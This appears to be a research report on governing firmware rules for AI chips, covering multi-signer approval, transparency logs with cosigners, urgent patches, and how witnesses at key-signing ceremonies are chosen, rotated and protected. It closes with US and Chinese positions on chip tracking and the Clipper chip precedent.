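Aarne and Petrie propose a basic configuration for international use. All signers must approve each change, an update lasts about three months, and a majority can extend the current version if the signers can't agree on the next one. The first versions might last only a month so that the signers can fix bugs quickly.

Requiring every signature protects each signer from rules that target it. Under the four-of-five rule in the example, four signers could slow down a type of chip used mainly by the fifth. But if everyone must agree, the rules can only be as strict as the most risk-tolerant signer will accept, and each additional signer makes agreement slower.

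Expiry dates make a veto much more powerful, because a signer can wait until the firmware has almost expired and then demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a signer that has found a way around the rules on its own chips, because it could disable everyone else's by refusing to sign.

Letting a majority extend the old version reduces this danger but creates another. After the signers agree on stricter rules in response to a new risk, a few of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of their own data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

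The number of signatures needed for an extension therefore matters a great deal. The table uses the example with five signers, in which new rules need four signatures.

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Signers needed for a secret extension | Signers needed to shut down every chip by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

The last two columns always add up to six, so the signers can't make one kind of abuse harder without making the other easier. With only three signers, any two form a majority and could impose their decisions on the third.

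Aarne and Petrie suggest two further remedies for secret extensions. Chips could report their firmware version to inspectors, although an owner could claim that some chips had been lost in transit when they were really in a secret data centre. Each signer could also keep its private key in a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two conflicting versions. The details need more research, and the method fails if someone has copied the key.

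If expired chips fell back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of stopping, a deadlock would do less damage, and states might accept not having a veto. Aarne and Petrie compare such rules to a bill of rights, because the rules would always allow small computations. However, the fallback would be very hard to build into early devices, and the signers might be unable to repair a flaw in it.

Another option is a ratchet, which only lets the rules become more permissive. Owners wouldn't have to fear abusive new rules, but the signers couldn't respond to a new danger by tightening the rules. One could also accept the veto, on the grounds that AI development affects everyone and should need the consent of all major powers. Aarne and Petrie think this would be more feasible if the veto applied only to chips used for research and development.

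### One quarterly update

Suppose version 11 of the firmware expires on 1 April. On 20 January the signers publish the source code of version 12, a summary of the changes and the hash of the finished file. After a 30-day notice period, each signer holds a ceremony in its own capital in the last week of February. Data centres then have about a month to install the new version.

Experts read source code, but chips run a file that a compiler makes from it, so someone has to confirm that the file comes from the published code. Two people who compile the same code may get slightly different files, because the compiler inserts the date or combines the parts in a different order. In a reproducible build, the developers remove these differences so that everyone gets an identical file, and therefore the same hash. A university in Brazil and a ministry in Japan could each compile version 12 and publish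 the hashes they get within a day.

A lay witness could then bring a printed hash from a university they trust and compare it with the hash on the screen just before the signer approves it. This would stop the insider described in the first section, who shows the signers one file and passes the HSM the hash of another. A doctored compiler could still insert the same back door into every copy. Peter Todd's complaint about the compiler used for the Zcash ceremony applies here, so the notice period should cover the compiler as well as the code.

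Witnesses could also use dated public records to confirm that the notice period lasted 30 days. Anyone can check from home that the right parties signed.

None of these checks shows that the code does what the summary says. For example, the summary might say that the code limits the size of training runs, while a mistake in the code resets the count whenever the operator pauses a run. Witnesses would still see the correct hash, even though the operator could evade the limit by pausing. Only people who read or test the code could discover the mistake, and they may miss it for years, as they did with the flaws in Zcash.

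Witnesses also couldn't rule out a second version of the rules. Each version needs signatures from four of the five signers, so at least three would have to sign both, knowingly or because an insider had deceived them. They could do so after the witnesses had left. Petrie and Aarne point out that a signer can easily prove it signed something by showing the signature, but proving it did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key.

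### Making secret rules useless

Chips could instead refuse any rules that aren't on a public list. Certificate transparency already applies this idea to websites. Certificate authorities send their certificates to public logs, which return signed promises to include them. Browsers check for these promises, and website owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested, like the false Google certificate that DigiNotar's intruder obtained.

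But the browser receives only the promise, so a dishonest log operator could show one list to the browser's user and another to the website's owner, which is called a split view. *Fortress* (2026) describes the usual guarantee as "eventual detection", meaning either everyone sees the same data or honest participants eventually discover the split. For AI chips, detection may come too late, because a company could finish a forbidden training run first.

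*Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (2026) defines being in a log to mean that once someone has presented an entry as logged, anyone who looks for it will find it. If they don't, it should be possible to identify who is responsible. That can be difficult because an attacker could replay an old message from an honest log and make the log appear responsible.

### How cosigners prevent a split view

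Cosigners are servers, run by other organisations, that check a log before its users rely on it. *Building a Transparent Keyserver* (2025), by the software developer Filippo Valsorda, explains how to add cosigners to an existing service.

The log condenses all its entries into a single hash. With four entries, A, B, C and D, it hashes each entry, then hashes the results for A and B together to get AB, does the same for C and D to get CD, and finally hashes AB with CD. The final result is called the root hash, and changing any entry would change it. To prove that C is in the log, the operator only has to supply the hash of D and the value AB. The user computes the remaining hashes and checks that the result matches the root hash. Even with a million entries, a proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

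A cosigner stores the last root hash it approved. Suppose it approved AB when the log had two entries. When the log grows to four, the operator sends the new root hash and the value CD. The cosigner combines CD with its stored AB and signs only if the result matches the new root hash. If the operator had replaced B, the two wouldn't match. The cosigner doesn't need to read the entries, and according to Valsorda the process adds less than a second.

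Users then accept a root hash only if enough cosigners have signed it. In Valsorda's example, signatures from any three of ten cosigners are enough. A dishonest log could show one list to three cosigners and a different list to three others, and both lists would have enough signatures even if every cosigner was honest. The people who check the log's contents would therefore need signatures from at least eight of the ten, because any group of eight shares at least one member with any group of three.

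Organisers could use seven cosigners for the chips and set the same minimum of five signatures for everyone. Any two groups of five cosigners would share at least three members, so the log's operator would need at least three dishonest cosigners to get two conflicting lists approved. Updates could continue with two cosigners offline.

Cosigners are servers that check only that everyone sees the same list. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, which calls these servers witnesses, explains that they couldn't tell whether a firmware log contained legitimate firmware. Monitors, which can be people or programs, have to read the entries. A-SIT, an Austrian technology centre, warns that logs don't automatically ensure that anyone notices an attack in time. Monitoring should be easier for chip rules than for websites, because the log would normally receive a few entries each quarter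 and an unexpected one would stand out.

### Who runs the cosigners today?

Cosigning works, but few independent organisations offer it. Sigsum is a free logging system that lets software developers detect unauthorised signatures made with their keys. In *Named policies for Sigsum*, Rudberg (2026) describes Sigsum's first standard policy for real use, which has two logs and three cosigners. A different company runs each cosigner, but all three companies have the same parent company, which Rudberg acknowledges is a weakness.

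Another network, ArmoredWitness, consists of 15 small devices in the homes or offices of trusted custodians. Its hardware and software designs are public, its builds are reproducible, and it records its own firmware in a log. However, according to a message on the Sigsum (2025) mailing list, Google staff choose the custodians and control the software updates. A chip that required signatures from ten of these devices would in effect rely on one company. In spring 2026 Google also offered cosigners for testing and was still preparing one for production.

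Browsers may soon give cosigning a much larger role. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) announced a programme to make website certificates secure against quantum computers. Today, an authority signs a certificate and then logs it. In the new design, according to slides from Transparency.dev, the authority logs the certificate first, then signs the log's latest state and collects cosignatures.

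According to *Welcome to mtcs@* (DeBlasio, 2026), Chrome plans to require signatures from both the authority and a separate organisation that keeps a full copy of the log. The plan wasn't final in April 2026, and Chrome expected a full launch in early 2027. DeBlasio writes that it has been hard to find enough log operators because there is little incentive to run a log, so authorities will at first have to keep copies of each other's logs. The same rule would suit the chips' signers, who have an obvious interest in watching one another.

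### Sigstore's public ceremony

Sigstore, a project that helps open-source developers sign their software, has used both a live audience and a public record. CNCF's *Announcing the Sigstore Root Key ceremony* (2021) invited viewers to watch on a live stream as five people, two from Red Hat and one each from Google, New York University and Purdue University, created keys. The plan was for viewers to check each public key as it appeared online and verify the five signatures on the project's first set of rules. They would also spread copies of the file as widely as possible, for example by tweeting its hash, to make it harder for anyone to pass off a different file later.

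Under its *root signing* instructions, Sigstore divided later ceremonies into rounds and kept the records of failed ones in a public folder named "defunct". It set the default threshold at three of the five key holders. The key holders no longer need to sign in a shared session. According to Sigstore's guide for signers, each reviews the proposed change online, signs it with their own device and submits the signature publicly. Kukkonen (2024) presented the new tools behind this change in *Rewriting root signing*.

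Sigstore is a good precedent for holding a public event when the keys are created and relying on public records for routine signatures. But it provides little evidence of how much the live audience mattered to users, who never had to choose between a project with an audience and one without.

Sigstore's *New TUF Trust Root and Client Compatibility* warned that some older programs couldn't accept an upcoming version of the root file. Users could install a newer program, but the same problem would be far more serious for chips. A chip that couldn't read its next update would stop working when the old one expired, so the organisers should test version 12 on a few chips of every model during the notice period.

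### What can a chip check without an internet connection?

A chip can check almost everything described so far without contacting anyone, if its maker has installed the public keys of both the cosigners and the rule signers. According to slides from KTH, a university in Stockholm, a Sigsum proof contains the log's size and root hash, the log's signature, the cosigners' dated signatures and the hashes that link the entry to the root. An operator could carry all of this to the chip on a memory stick.

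For long-term use, the signatures would have to resist quantum computers. Sigsum's current signatures don't, but Chrome plans to require a scheme that does. At 4,627 bytes each, the size used in Caliptra's certificates, one signature from the log and five from cosigners would total about 28 kilobytes.

A proof that version 11 is in the log doesn't show that it is the latest version, a limitation Valsorda notes for his own system. For chip rules, the log would be so short that the operator could give the chip all of it, and the chip could check for a newer version itself. If each entry were 100 bytes, a log with 100 entries would add only 10 kilobytes.

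An owner could still supply an old copy of the log, so the chip should also check the dates on the cosigners' signatures. Suppose it accepts an extension only with a copy less than a week old. If version 12 entered the log in February, anyone trying to extend version 11 in late March would have to supply a copy that lists version 12, and the chip would refuse. The signers could then safely allow two of the five to extend old rules, because nobody could do it secretly after agreeing to new ones. This would also raise the number of signers needed to shut down every chip from three to four.

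The protection depends on the chip's clock and on at least five of the seven cosigners being honest. It doesn't work on a chip whose owner has disabled the checks. Petrie and Aarne describe attackers who disturb a chip's power supply at the moment it checks a signature, so that it accepts firmware it should have rejected.

### What would people in the room add?

If chips reject unlogged rules, a thief with copies of four signers' keys would have to publish his rules in the log before any chip would accept them, and monitors could raise the alarm. Witnesses at a quarterly signing would therefore have less to guard against than witnesses at a ceremony without a log.

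Witnesses could still prevent mistakes that a log would only record, by noticing a wrong hash before the signing. Once chips have installed the wrong file, rollback protection stops them from returning to the previous one, so the signers have to prepare another version.

Witnesses can also confirm who took part. A valid signature shows that someone used the private key, but not that it was the official the government had authorised. A witness in the room can check the official's identity and hear them read the hash aloud from their own copy.

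Witnesses could also do a simple check for use of the HSM between ceremonies. If it displays the number of signatures it has made, they can compare this with the number at the end of the previous ceremony. A count of 14 at the end of the November ceremony and 15 at the start of the February one would mean that somebody had used the key in between. But a doctored HSM could display a false number, and the count wouldn't include signatures made with a copied key.

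These checks are useful, but two or three witnesses in each capital could do them. Experts would generally do more good by reading the code during the notice period than by watching the signing. Larger audiences make more sense when signers create new keys or change the list of signers.

### Urgent patches

A security flaw may not leave time for a notice period. After Hornby found the Zcash flaw in May 2026, the developers closed it within days. If they had published the repaired code and waited 30 days before putting it into effect, attackers could have compared it with the old code and found the flaw themselves.

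Signing a patch quickly doesn't stop an owner who wants to exploit the flaw from keeping the old version until it expires, which could take almost three months. Weekly licences would solve this, because the next licence could require the patched version, but the signers would need to have set them up before the emergency.

The signers could give an emergency team a key that works only until the next quarterly ceremony. Software projects already delegate some signing this way. Sigstore's main key holders authorise online keys for routine signatures, and Sigstore says they must sign again to change one of these keys. A status page from Thomson Reuters (2026), which uses the same tools, lists a main file valid until June 2027 and a file signed automatically in June 2026 that lasts about a week.

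These online keys mostly confirm that a list of files is current, so they are a better model for issuing licences than for approving patches. A patch is new code, and a chip can't check whether it only repairs a flaw or also changes the rules. Anyone who stole the emergency key and signed a malicious patch would have as much power as four signers until that patch expired.

Alternatively, the usual signers could approve the patch immediately and let outsiders review it later. They would log the patch's hash at once, which would reveal nothing about the flaw, and publish the source code after most chips had installed it. The patch would expire after 30 days unless the signers renewed it following a public review. The signers would have to be on call, though. If each had a 20% chance of being unreachable on a given day, there would be a 26% chance that fewer than four could be reached. Requiring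 only three signatures for short-lived patches would reduce the chance of falling short to 6%, but would make misuse easier, as calculated in the previous section.

A third method is to change only a setting. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a smaller majority could approve changes within a range the signers had fixed in advance. For example, three signers might be able to lower the limit on training runs by up to a factor of ten. The chip can check the range itself, so a thief with three keys could do only limited harm. Changing a setting can't repair faulty code, but it could turn off the faulty feature if the developers had included a switch for it.

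| Method | Likely speed | Can it repair faulty code? | What stolen keys would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency key | Hours | Yes | Any rules, until the patch expires |
| Immediate signing with later review | A day or two | Yes | Any rules, until the patch expires, but the thief needs three or four keys |
| Change to a setting | A day or less | No, but it can turn off a faulty feature | Changes within the fixed range |

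Changing a setting first and then signing a patch for later review seems safest. The emergency key is faster, but it gives thieves a single target and removes much of the protection that four separate signers provide.

Witnesses probably couldn't attend the emergency signing of a patch, but each signer could film it and release the recording with the patch's source code. Anyone could then compile the code and compare the hash of the result with the one in the log. If the hashes didn't match, reviewers could demand an explanation before the signers renewed the patch.

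## Who should the witnesses be, and how often should they change?

A routine signing may need only two or three witnesses, but somebody has to choose them, and an operator with something to hide will prefer people who don't ask questions. ICANN relies on expert volunteers, political parties send agents to watch each other at polling stations, and certificate authorities hire accredited professionals. Organisers could also draw members of the public by lot, as courts do for juries, or admit anyone who applies.

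| Witnesses | Skill | Independence | Access to secret sites | Public credibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert volunteers | High | Good, unless the organisers pick their friends | Possible after background checks | High among specialists |
| Nominees of rival parties | Varies | Loyal to their own side, but keen to catch the other | Difficult, because hosts will suspect spying | High with their own side |
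| Accredited professionals | High | Weak if the operator chooses and pays them | Easiest, because they are used to keeping clients' secrets | High with regulators |
| Members of the public drawn by lot | Low without training | High if the draw is fair | Difficult, because hosts will want to vet them | Possibly the highest, but untested |
| Anyone who applies | Unpredictable | Unknown, because an attacker can apply too | Only where visitors are welcome | Good if many different people come |

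These ratings are judgements, since no known experiment has compared all five. ICANN's volunteers illustrate why it matters who chooses the witnesses. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* exclude anyone from ICANN, Verisign or PTI, the ICANN affiliate that carries out IANA's work. The 14 crypto officers come from 13 countries, and only one is from the United States. But ICANN selects them itself and keeps its discussions of candidates confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether it passed over an applicant it expected to be difficult.

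Witnesses nominated by rival states have the strongest motive to find fault, which would be valuable when states suspect each other. But they could also agree to ignore a problem that suits both their governments, and a country with no nominee would not hear about it.

Professionals do better when the organisation they are checking can't choose them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, when the true figures were typically higher. Their experiment put 233 of 473 plants under a new system, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes. Auditors were randomly assigned to plants and received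 a fixed fee from a central fund, and independent agencies rechecked some of their reports. In the second year, the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Auditors in the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed the selection, pay and checking together, the experiment doesn't show how much random assignment achieved by itself.

Admitting anyone who applies is easy to abuse, as happened with the friendly election missions. If an operator's allies send in 90 applications and real outsiders send in ten, even a fair draw for ten seats will give allies nine of them on average.

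### A German court's case for lay witnesses

The best argument for including witnesses without technical training comes from a ruling about voting machines. In Germany's 2005 federal election, some polling stations used Nedap computers, which stored votes only electronically. The German Federal Constitutional Court (2009) held that their use was unconstitutional. It reasoned that elections belong to the whole people, so each citizen must be able to check the central steps reliably and "without any special prior technical knowledge".

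The Court was worried about scale, because one faulty program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas falsifying paper votes takes a lot of effort and carries a high risk of discovery. The authorities had tested a sample machine, and local officials were responsible for storing the machines safely. The judges decided that such precautions couldn't make up for citizens being unable to check the result themselves. Publishing the source code wouldn't help much either, because only specialists could evaluate it. But the Court would accept a machine that also printed each vote on paper, so that the voter could check it and anyone could recount the papers later.

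Germany's interior ministry had objected that letting anyone verify every technical detail would overstretch the principle of public elections. The Court responded by limiting the requirement to the essential steps. Officials may do some preparatory work out of public view, and postal voting is an acceptable exception because it helps more people vote. The Court also let the election result stand.

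The same reasoning partly applies to AI chips. Rules on a million chips would affect people in many countries, and if only engineers can tell whether the signers followed the procedure, everyone else has to trust the engineers. However, the Court based its requirement on the fact that a parliament gets its power from voters, and a chip maker or a group of rule signers doesn't. It also required that every citizen be able to check, whereas seven people in a room would be checking on everyone else's behalf.

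The ruling is also hard to apply to a private key, which has no equivalent of the paper ballot. Under a strict reading, no key created inside an HSM would satisfy it. The ruling better supports checks that anyone can repeat at home, such as comparing the hash of new firmware with the one in a public log. Lay witnesses are second best, for steps that nobody can check later.

### Would it be theatre?

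Organisers can make a ceremony easy to follow by hiding everything difficult. A chip maker could invite retired teachers to compare the numbers on tamper-evident bags while a hardware security module that had been tampered with leaked the key. The teachers would truthfully report that the numbers matched, and newspapers might present this as proof that the key was safe. The public would then be worse off than with no witnesses, because people would have stopped asking whether the key was safe.

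Even a sound ceremony may not change who holds power. Shortly before ICANN first signed the root, a commentary on CircleID argued that cryptography merely moves control of information to fewer parties, in this case organisations that already managed the root. A volunteer who watches one of these organisations use its key gains no control over it.

Experts and laypeople can check different things, which answers the charge of theatre. Kolkman's 2014 comment to ICANN, *Comment to TCR DNSSEC Keysigning*, mentions a suggestion to put the smart cards in hard plastic boxes, because someone could push sharp needles through a bag and activate a card without visibly damaging the bag. A teacher would be unlikely to think of that, but could report that the operator skipped a page of the script or that the experts never received the code they had asked to see. The teacher also has no contract with a chip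 maker to lose, while many people who understand HSMs may have one.

The German judges divided the work in a similar way. They heard two computer security specialists, one on whether later examinations could reveal tampering and the other on how to compare a machine's software with the approved sample. The judges then made their own decision.

This division works only if the witness statements are precise. A lay witness can state that the hash on the screen matched the one on their card, but shouldn't state that the key is secure. Critics would be right to call the ceremony theatre if organisers asked laypeople to sign the second statement.

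### Bribery and inattention

Drawing witnesses by lot is a good defence against bribery. Suppose the organisers draw seven people from a pool of 100, and an attacker has bribed 20 of them. Of the roughly 16 billion possible groups of seven, 77,520 consist entirely of bribed people, so the chance of drawing such a group is about 5 in a million. To have an even chance that all seven witnesses are bribed, the attacker would have to bribe 91 members of the pool.

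Honest witnesses who miss errors are a much bigger problem. If each of seven honest witnesses has a 6.6% chance of noticing an error, the group will catch it only 38% of the time (1 − 0.934⁷). The 6.6% comes from unprompted voters in the Ann Arbor ballot experiment, and no one has measured the rate for witnesses at a key ceremony. The calculation also assumes that witnesses miss errors independently of each other, so the true figure could be lower.

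Adding the bribes to this calculation reduces the chance of detection from 38% to about 32%. Making the witnesses more attentive has a far larger effect. If they noticed errors 86% of the time, as the best-prompted voters did, the group would catch more than 99.9% of errors even with a fifth of the pool bribed.

The defence against bribery also depends on when the draw happens. An attacker who learns the names a month before the ceremony needs to bribe only seven people. Organisers could train the whole pool in advance and draw the seven the evening before the ceremony, which is practical if its members live near the capital where the signer works.

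Vetting can also undermine the draw. Suppose the organisers draw ten names and let the host government reject three without giving a reason. If that government is the one paying the bribes, it needs only seven of the ten to be its own people. The chance of this is about 1 in 2,600, 80 times higher than before. It would be safer to vet the whole pool before the draw and publish how many people the government rejected.

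### How long should a witness serve?

Crypto officers used to serve for a long time. João Damas, for example, was a crypto officer for El Segundo from 2010 to 2025, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*, which lists everyone who has held such a role. At the start of 2022, ten of the 14 officers had served since 2010. By November 2026, only one of those ten remained, and 11 of the 14 officers had started in 2022 or later.

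ICANN asked for comments on this in 2014. Moonesamy, a serving officer, wrote in *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) of knowing no way to assess whether the representatives did their job effectively. Kolkman wanted a transparent process for renewing the group, with some preference for specialists. ICANN At-Large's *Review of Trusted Community Representation in Root Zone DNSSEC Key Signing Ceremonies* (2014) records that ICANN's advisory committee for individual internet users was divided. Some members thought indefinite terms were fine. Others wanted limits and pointed out that the world's 2.6 billion internet users should include enough candidates.

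The current rules still set no fixed term, but ICANN can make an officer retire after more than five years. It starts with those who have served longest and replaces at most one per ceremony, to limit disruption and let the others pass on what they know. With four ceremonies a year, replacing all 14 officers would take at least three and a half years. In *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, IANA asks departing officers to attend a final ceremony and hand over their credentials to their successors. The recovery key share holders have no term limit, and three of the seven have served since 2010.

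It also matters which officers attend. Since any three of the seven cards activate an HSM, Kolkman calculated that at least five officers must check their bags to rule out secret tampering with three cards. ICANN usually has four attend, which leaves three bags unchecked. If the same three officers missed two ceremonies in a row at their site, tampering with their bags could go unnoticed for a year. ICANN could prevent this by ensuring that anyone who misses one ceremony attends the next.

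Nobody seems to have measured how rotating witnesses affects key ceremonies, but researchers have measured the effects of rotation in financial auditing. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step down after five years and stay away for another five. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, studied 3,333 companies and 3,852 changes of partner between 2008 and 2014. Their measures of audit quality included corrected accounts, fraud scores and the findings of official inspectors. On average, audits didn't get worse over a partner's term, and a new partner's fresh look brought little benefit. Audit teams worked more hours in the first year after a change, apparently because the new partner had to get to know the client.

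*On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version by Gipper, Hail and Leuz, adds that changes were more disruptive when several members of a team were new at once. This supports ICANN's practice of replacing one officer at a time. But the study compared partners in the first few years of a term with partners near the end of one. The researchers suggest that five years may be short enough to prevent a serious decline, so their results can't show that 15 years would be harmless.

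Evidence from elsewhere is more favourable to rotation. In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang found that auditors in China corrected companies' accounts more often in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. CUHK Business School, where Zhang was a professor, gives the sample as 6,341 yearly audits and quotes his explanation that departing partners clean up the accounts before a colleague sees them. If he is right, people are more careful when they know a successor will look at their work. In *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations* (2024), Federsel found that changing the whole firm brought more benefit in Europe, while changing only the partner may have limited influence. A ministry that replaces its witness with another official from the same department may therefore gain little.

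Auditors differ somewhat from witnesses because they work for months and have legal duties. These studies also didn't measure bribery, so a calculation is more useful for that risk. If all seven members of a permanent group were bribed, they would witness all 20 quarterly ceremonies held over five years. If seven witnesses were instead drawn from the pool described above for each ceremony, the chance that at least one of the 20 groups would be entirely bribed is about 1 in 10,000.

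Rotation also gives witnesses more chances to catch a repeated mistake. If an operator makes the same visible error at four ceremonies, and each new group has a 38% chance of catching it, there is an 85% chance that at least one group will. But an insider copies a key only once, so later groups won't see it. Rotation also doesn't help against a hidden flaw in an HSM, or against organisers who fill the pool with their friends.

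Changing witnesses also has a drawback, because experienced witnesses know what the equipment and seals should look like. ICANN lets officers put their cards inside a tamper-evident bag of their choice, and this extra seal is most useful when the same person returns to inspect it. It would be sensible to keep expert witnesses for up to five years, replace them one at a time, and draw new lay witnesses for every ceremony.

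### Pay, training and pressure

ICANN's Trusted Community Representatives originally paid their own travel costs, which was meant to keep them independent. One of them, Moonesamy, could not afford to attend the February 2012 ceremony, and noted that the auditor was considered independent despite being paid. Requiring volunteers to buy tickets to the United States also favours people from rich countries or large companies. ICANN now offers airfare and accommodation, plus a stipend that IANA's *Call for volunteers as Trusted Community Representatives* says is for incidental costs. This support is optional, according to IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*, and the work is still unpaid.

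Kolkman preferred an independent, audited body to distribute the money, and some At-Large members wanted an external fund with limits on who could contribute. Either would resemble the central fund in Gujarat. Lay witnesses can't be expected to give up their wages, so the fund could pay them a daily fee that doesn't depend on what they report. If five signers each held quarterly ceremonies, paying seven witnesses $300 a day for three days at each ceremony would cost $126,000 a year before travel, roughly the price of four AI chips.

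Someone other than the operator should train the witnesses, because the operator could teach them to overlook a particular step. New witnesses could follow the ones they replace for a while before taking over, as new partners at large audit firms often do. Filip attended ICANN's second ceremony in 2010 as a visitor, 12 years before becoming an officer. Lay witnesses could practise in a rehearsal with deliberate mistakes, and only those who caught most of the mistakes would stay in the pool.

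Pressure on witnesses has had less attention. Moonesamy reported that someone at a public meeting asked whether ICANN's security plans considered coercion, and left the question for ICANN to address. ICANN publishes the names and countries of its representatives, which tells the public who they are but also gives an attacker a list of people to pressure. With lay witnesses, the organisers could publish a hash of the pool's membership list before the draw and reveal the seven names only after the ceremony. They would need to add a long random number to the list before hashing it, so that nobody could test guesses against the hash.

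Governments can also keep witnesses away. A serving representative warns in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the US government could prevent foreign representatives from doing their job, because both of ICANN's sites are in the United States. Five chip signers in five capitals would avoid dependence on a single country, but each country could still refuse visas to the others' witnesses. The other signers could respond by refusing to add that country's new public key to the chips.

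### Secrecy and the right to disagree

A chip maker will want witnesses to sign confidentiality agreements. An agreement can reasonably protect the layout of a production line, but one that covers everything a witness sees would make the visit pointless. The agreement should list the secrets it protects and state that it never covers a mismatch, a skipped step or a refusal to show something. Holding rule-signing ceremonies in an ordinary government building would avoid most of the problem, because the room would contain no trade secrets.

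Little in ICANN's ceremony room is secret, but IANA's *Key Management Facility House Rules* (2019) forbid visitors to record anything elsewhere on the premises. A visitor who saw a guard leave a door open there could report it but would have no recording as evidence.

Witnesses' freedom to disagree is harder to protect than their access. Moonesamy pointed out that ICANN might act against an officer whose honest assessment didn't suit its interests. Moonesamy is the only officer still in place from 2010, so ICANN evidently didn't punish this criticism. But one case isn't much reassurance, because ICANN decides exactly when officers retire and may dismiss an officer who can't attend at least one ceremony a year.

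The agenda in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) ends with a half-hour debrief for in-person attendees. The published materials include no record of that discussion. At-Large had asked that representatives write full public reports listing any concerns.

Chip ceremonies could give every witness the right to publish a dissenting statement. Each witness would write their statement before talking to the others, and the organisers would publish all of them unedited and could add a reply. An independent person could black out a listed trade secret, but would have to show where.

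Each witness must have the right to publish individually. If the group published only what a majority agreed on, an attacker would need to control only four of the seven witnesses instead of all seven. With 20 bribed members in the pool of 100, the chance of selecting at least four of them is 2.8%, almost 6,000 times the chance of selecting seven.

Individual dissent also has a drawback, because the same draw has an 80% chance of including at least one bribed witness, who could invent a complaint to discredit an honest ceremony. Organisers can limit the damage by asking for specific claims. If a witness writes that the number on the second bag differed from the script at 2.15 p.m., anyone can check the footage from that minute.

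## Would witnessing convince rival states and chip buyers?

People who attend a root key ceremony may distrust ICANN, but they all want the DNS to keep working. Chip controls would also affect people who want them to fail. A Chinese company that relies on smuggled chips gains if location checks don't work, and the owner of a foreign data centre may fear that whoever holds the keys will one day switch it off. Witnesses can tell both of them whether the operator followed the ceremony's script, but that helps only if they were worried that the operator wouldn't follow it.

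### What each side objects to

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster were among the sponsors of a House version. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the US bureau that enforces export rules has very limited resources, and a Financial Times investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had secretly reached China in three months. The sponsors want chips to help enforce existing rules. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that location checks would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or at most $12.5 million a year.

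Some legislators distrust the chip maker as well as the smugglers. At a hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott asked whether companies could be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has raised a buyer's concerns about the same technology. On 31 July 2025 it summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in the H20, a chip designed to comply with US export limits. It pointed out that US legislators wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had described tracking and remote shutdown of Nvidia's chips as mature technology. It asked Nvidia for documents to show that the H20 was safe, but a company can't easily prove that a chip with billions of transistors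 has no hidden function. A year later, Beijing called US plans for new chip laws a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

Nvidia told the regulator that its chips had no back doors, and on 5 August 2025 it argued publicly that they should never have them. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes Nvidia as saying there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". Nvidia reasoned that hackers would find any remote control built into the hardware and that customers would stop trusting American products. It accepted software that owners choose to run, such as the feature that finds a lost phone.

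The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, joined other trade bodies in July 2025 in asking for a review of technical feasibility before any legislation, and in March 2026 it called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster is a sponsor of the Act, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and didn't respond to journalists, though its actions since then suggest that he was right.

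Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, was optional when the company first described it (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use the software. It already covered more than 100,000 chips, and US government audits use its records (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

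| Party | Main concern | What a witnessed key ceremony could offer |
|---|---|---|
| US sponsors | Chips reach China unnoticed | Some evidence that nobody at the factory copied the keys that identify chips |
| China's regulator | The US government could track or disable chips | Almost nothing, because the concern is about the authorised user of the key |
| Nvidia in 2025 | Hackers could exploit a built-in control, and buyers would leave | A lower risk of stolen keys, but the control would still exist |
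| Semiconductor Industry Association | The technology is unproven and costly | Nothing |

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's August 2025 statement cited the Clipper chip as a warning. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The government kept a copy of each chip's unique key so that police with legal authority could listen. To prevent abuse, it split each copy between two federal agencies, and neither half was useful alone.

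The plan included a key ceremony. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist who supported Clipper, described it that month in *The Clipper Chip: A Technical Summary*. A representative of each agency would enter a vault and type a secret random number into a laptop. The laptop would combine the numbers to produce keys for about 300 chips and save the two halves of each key on separate discs. The representatives could then destroy the laptop so that no copy remained in it. Much like the better ceremonies in earlier sections, the plan had two key holders, used randomness from both and dealt with leftover copies.

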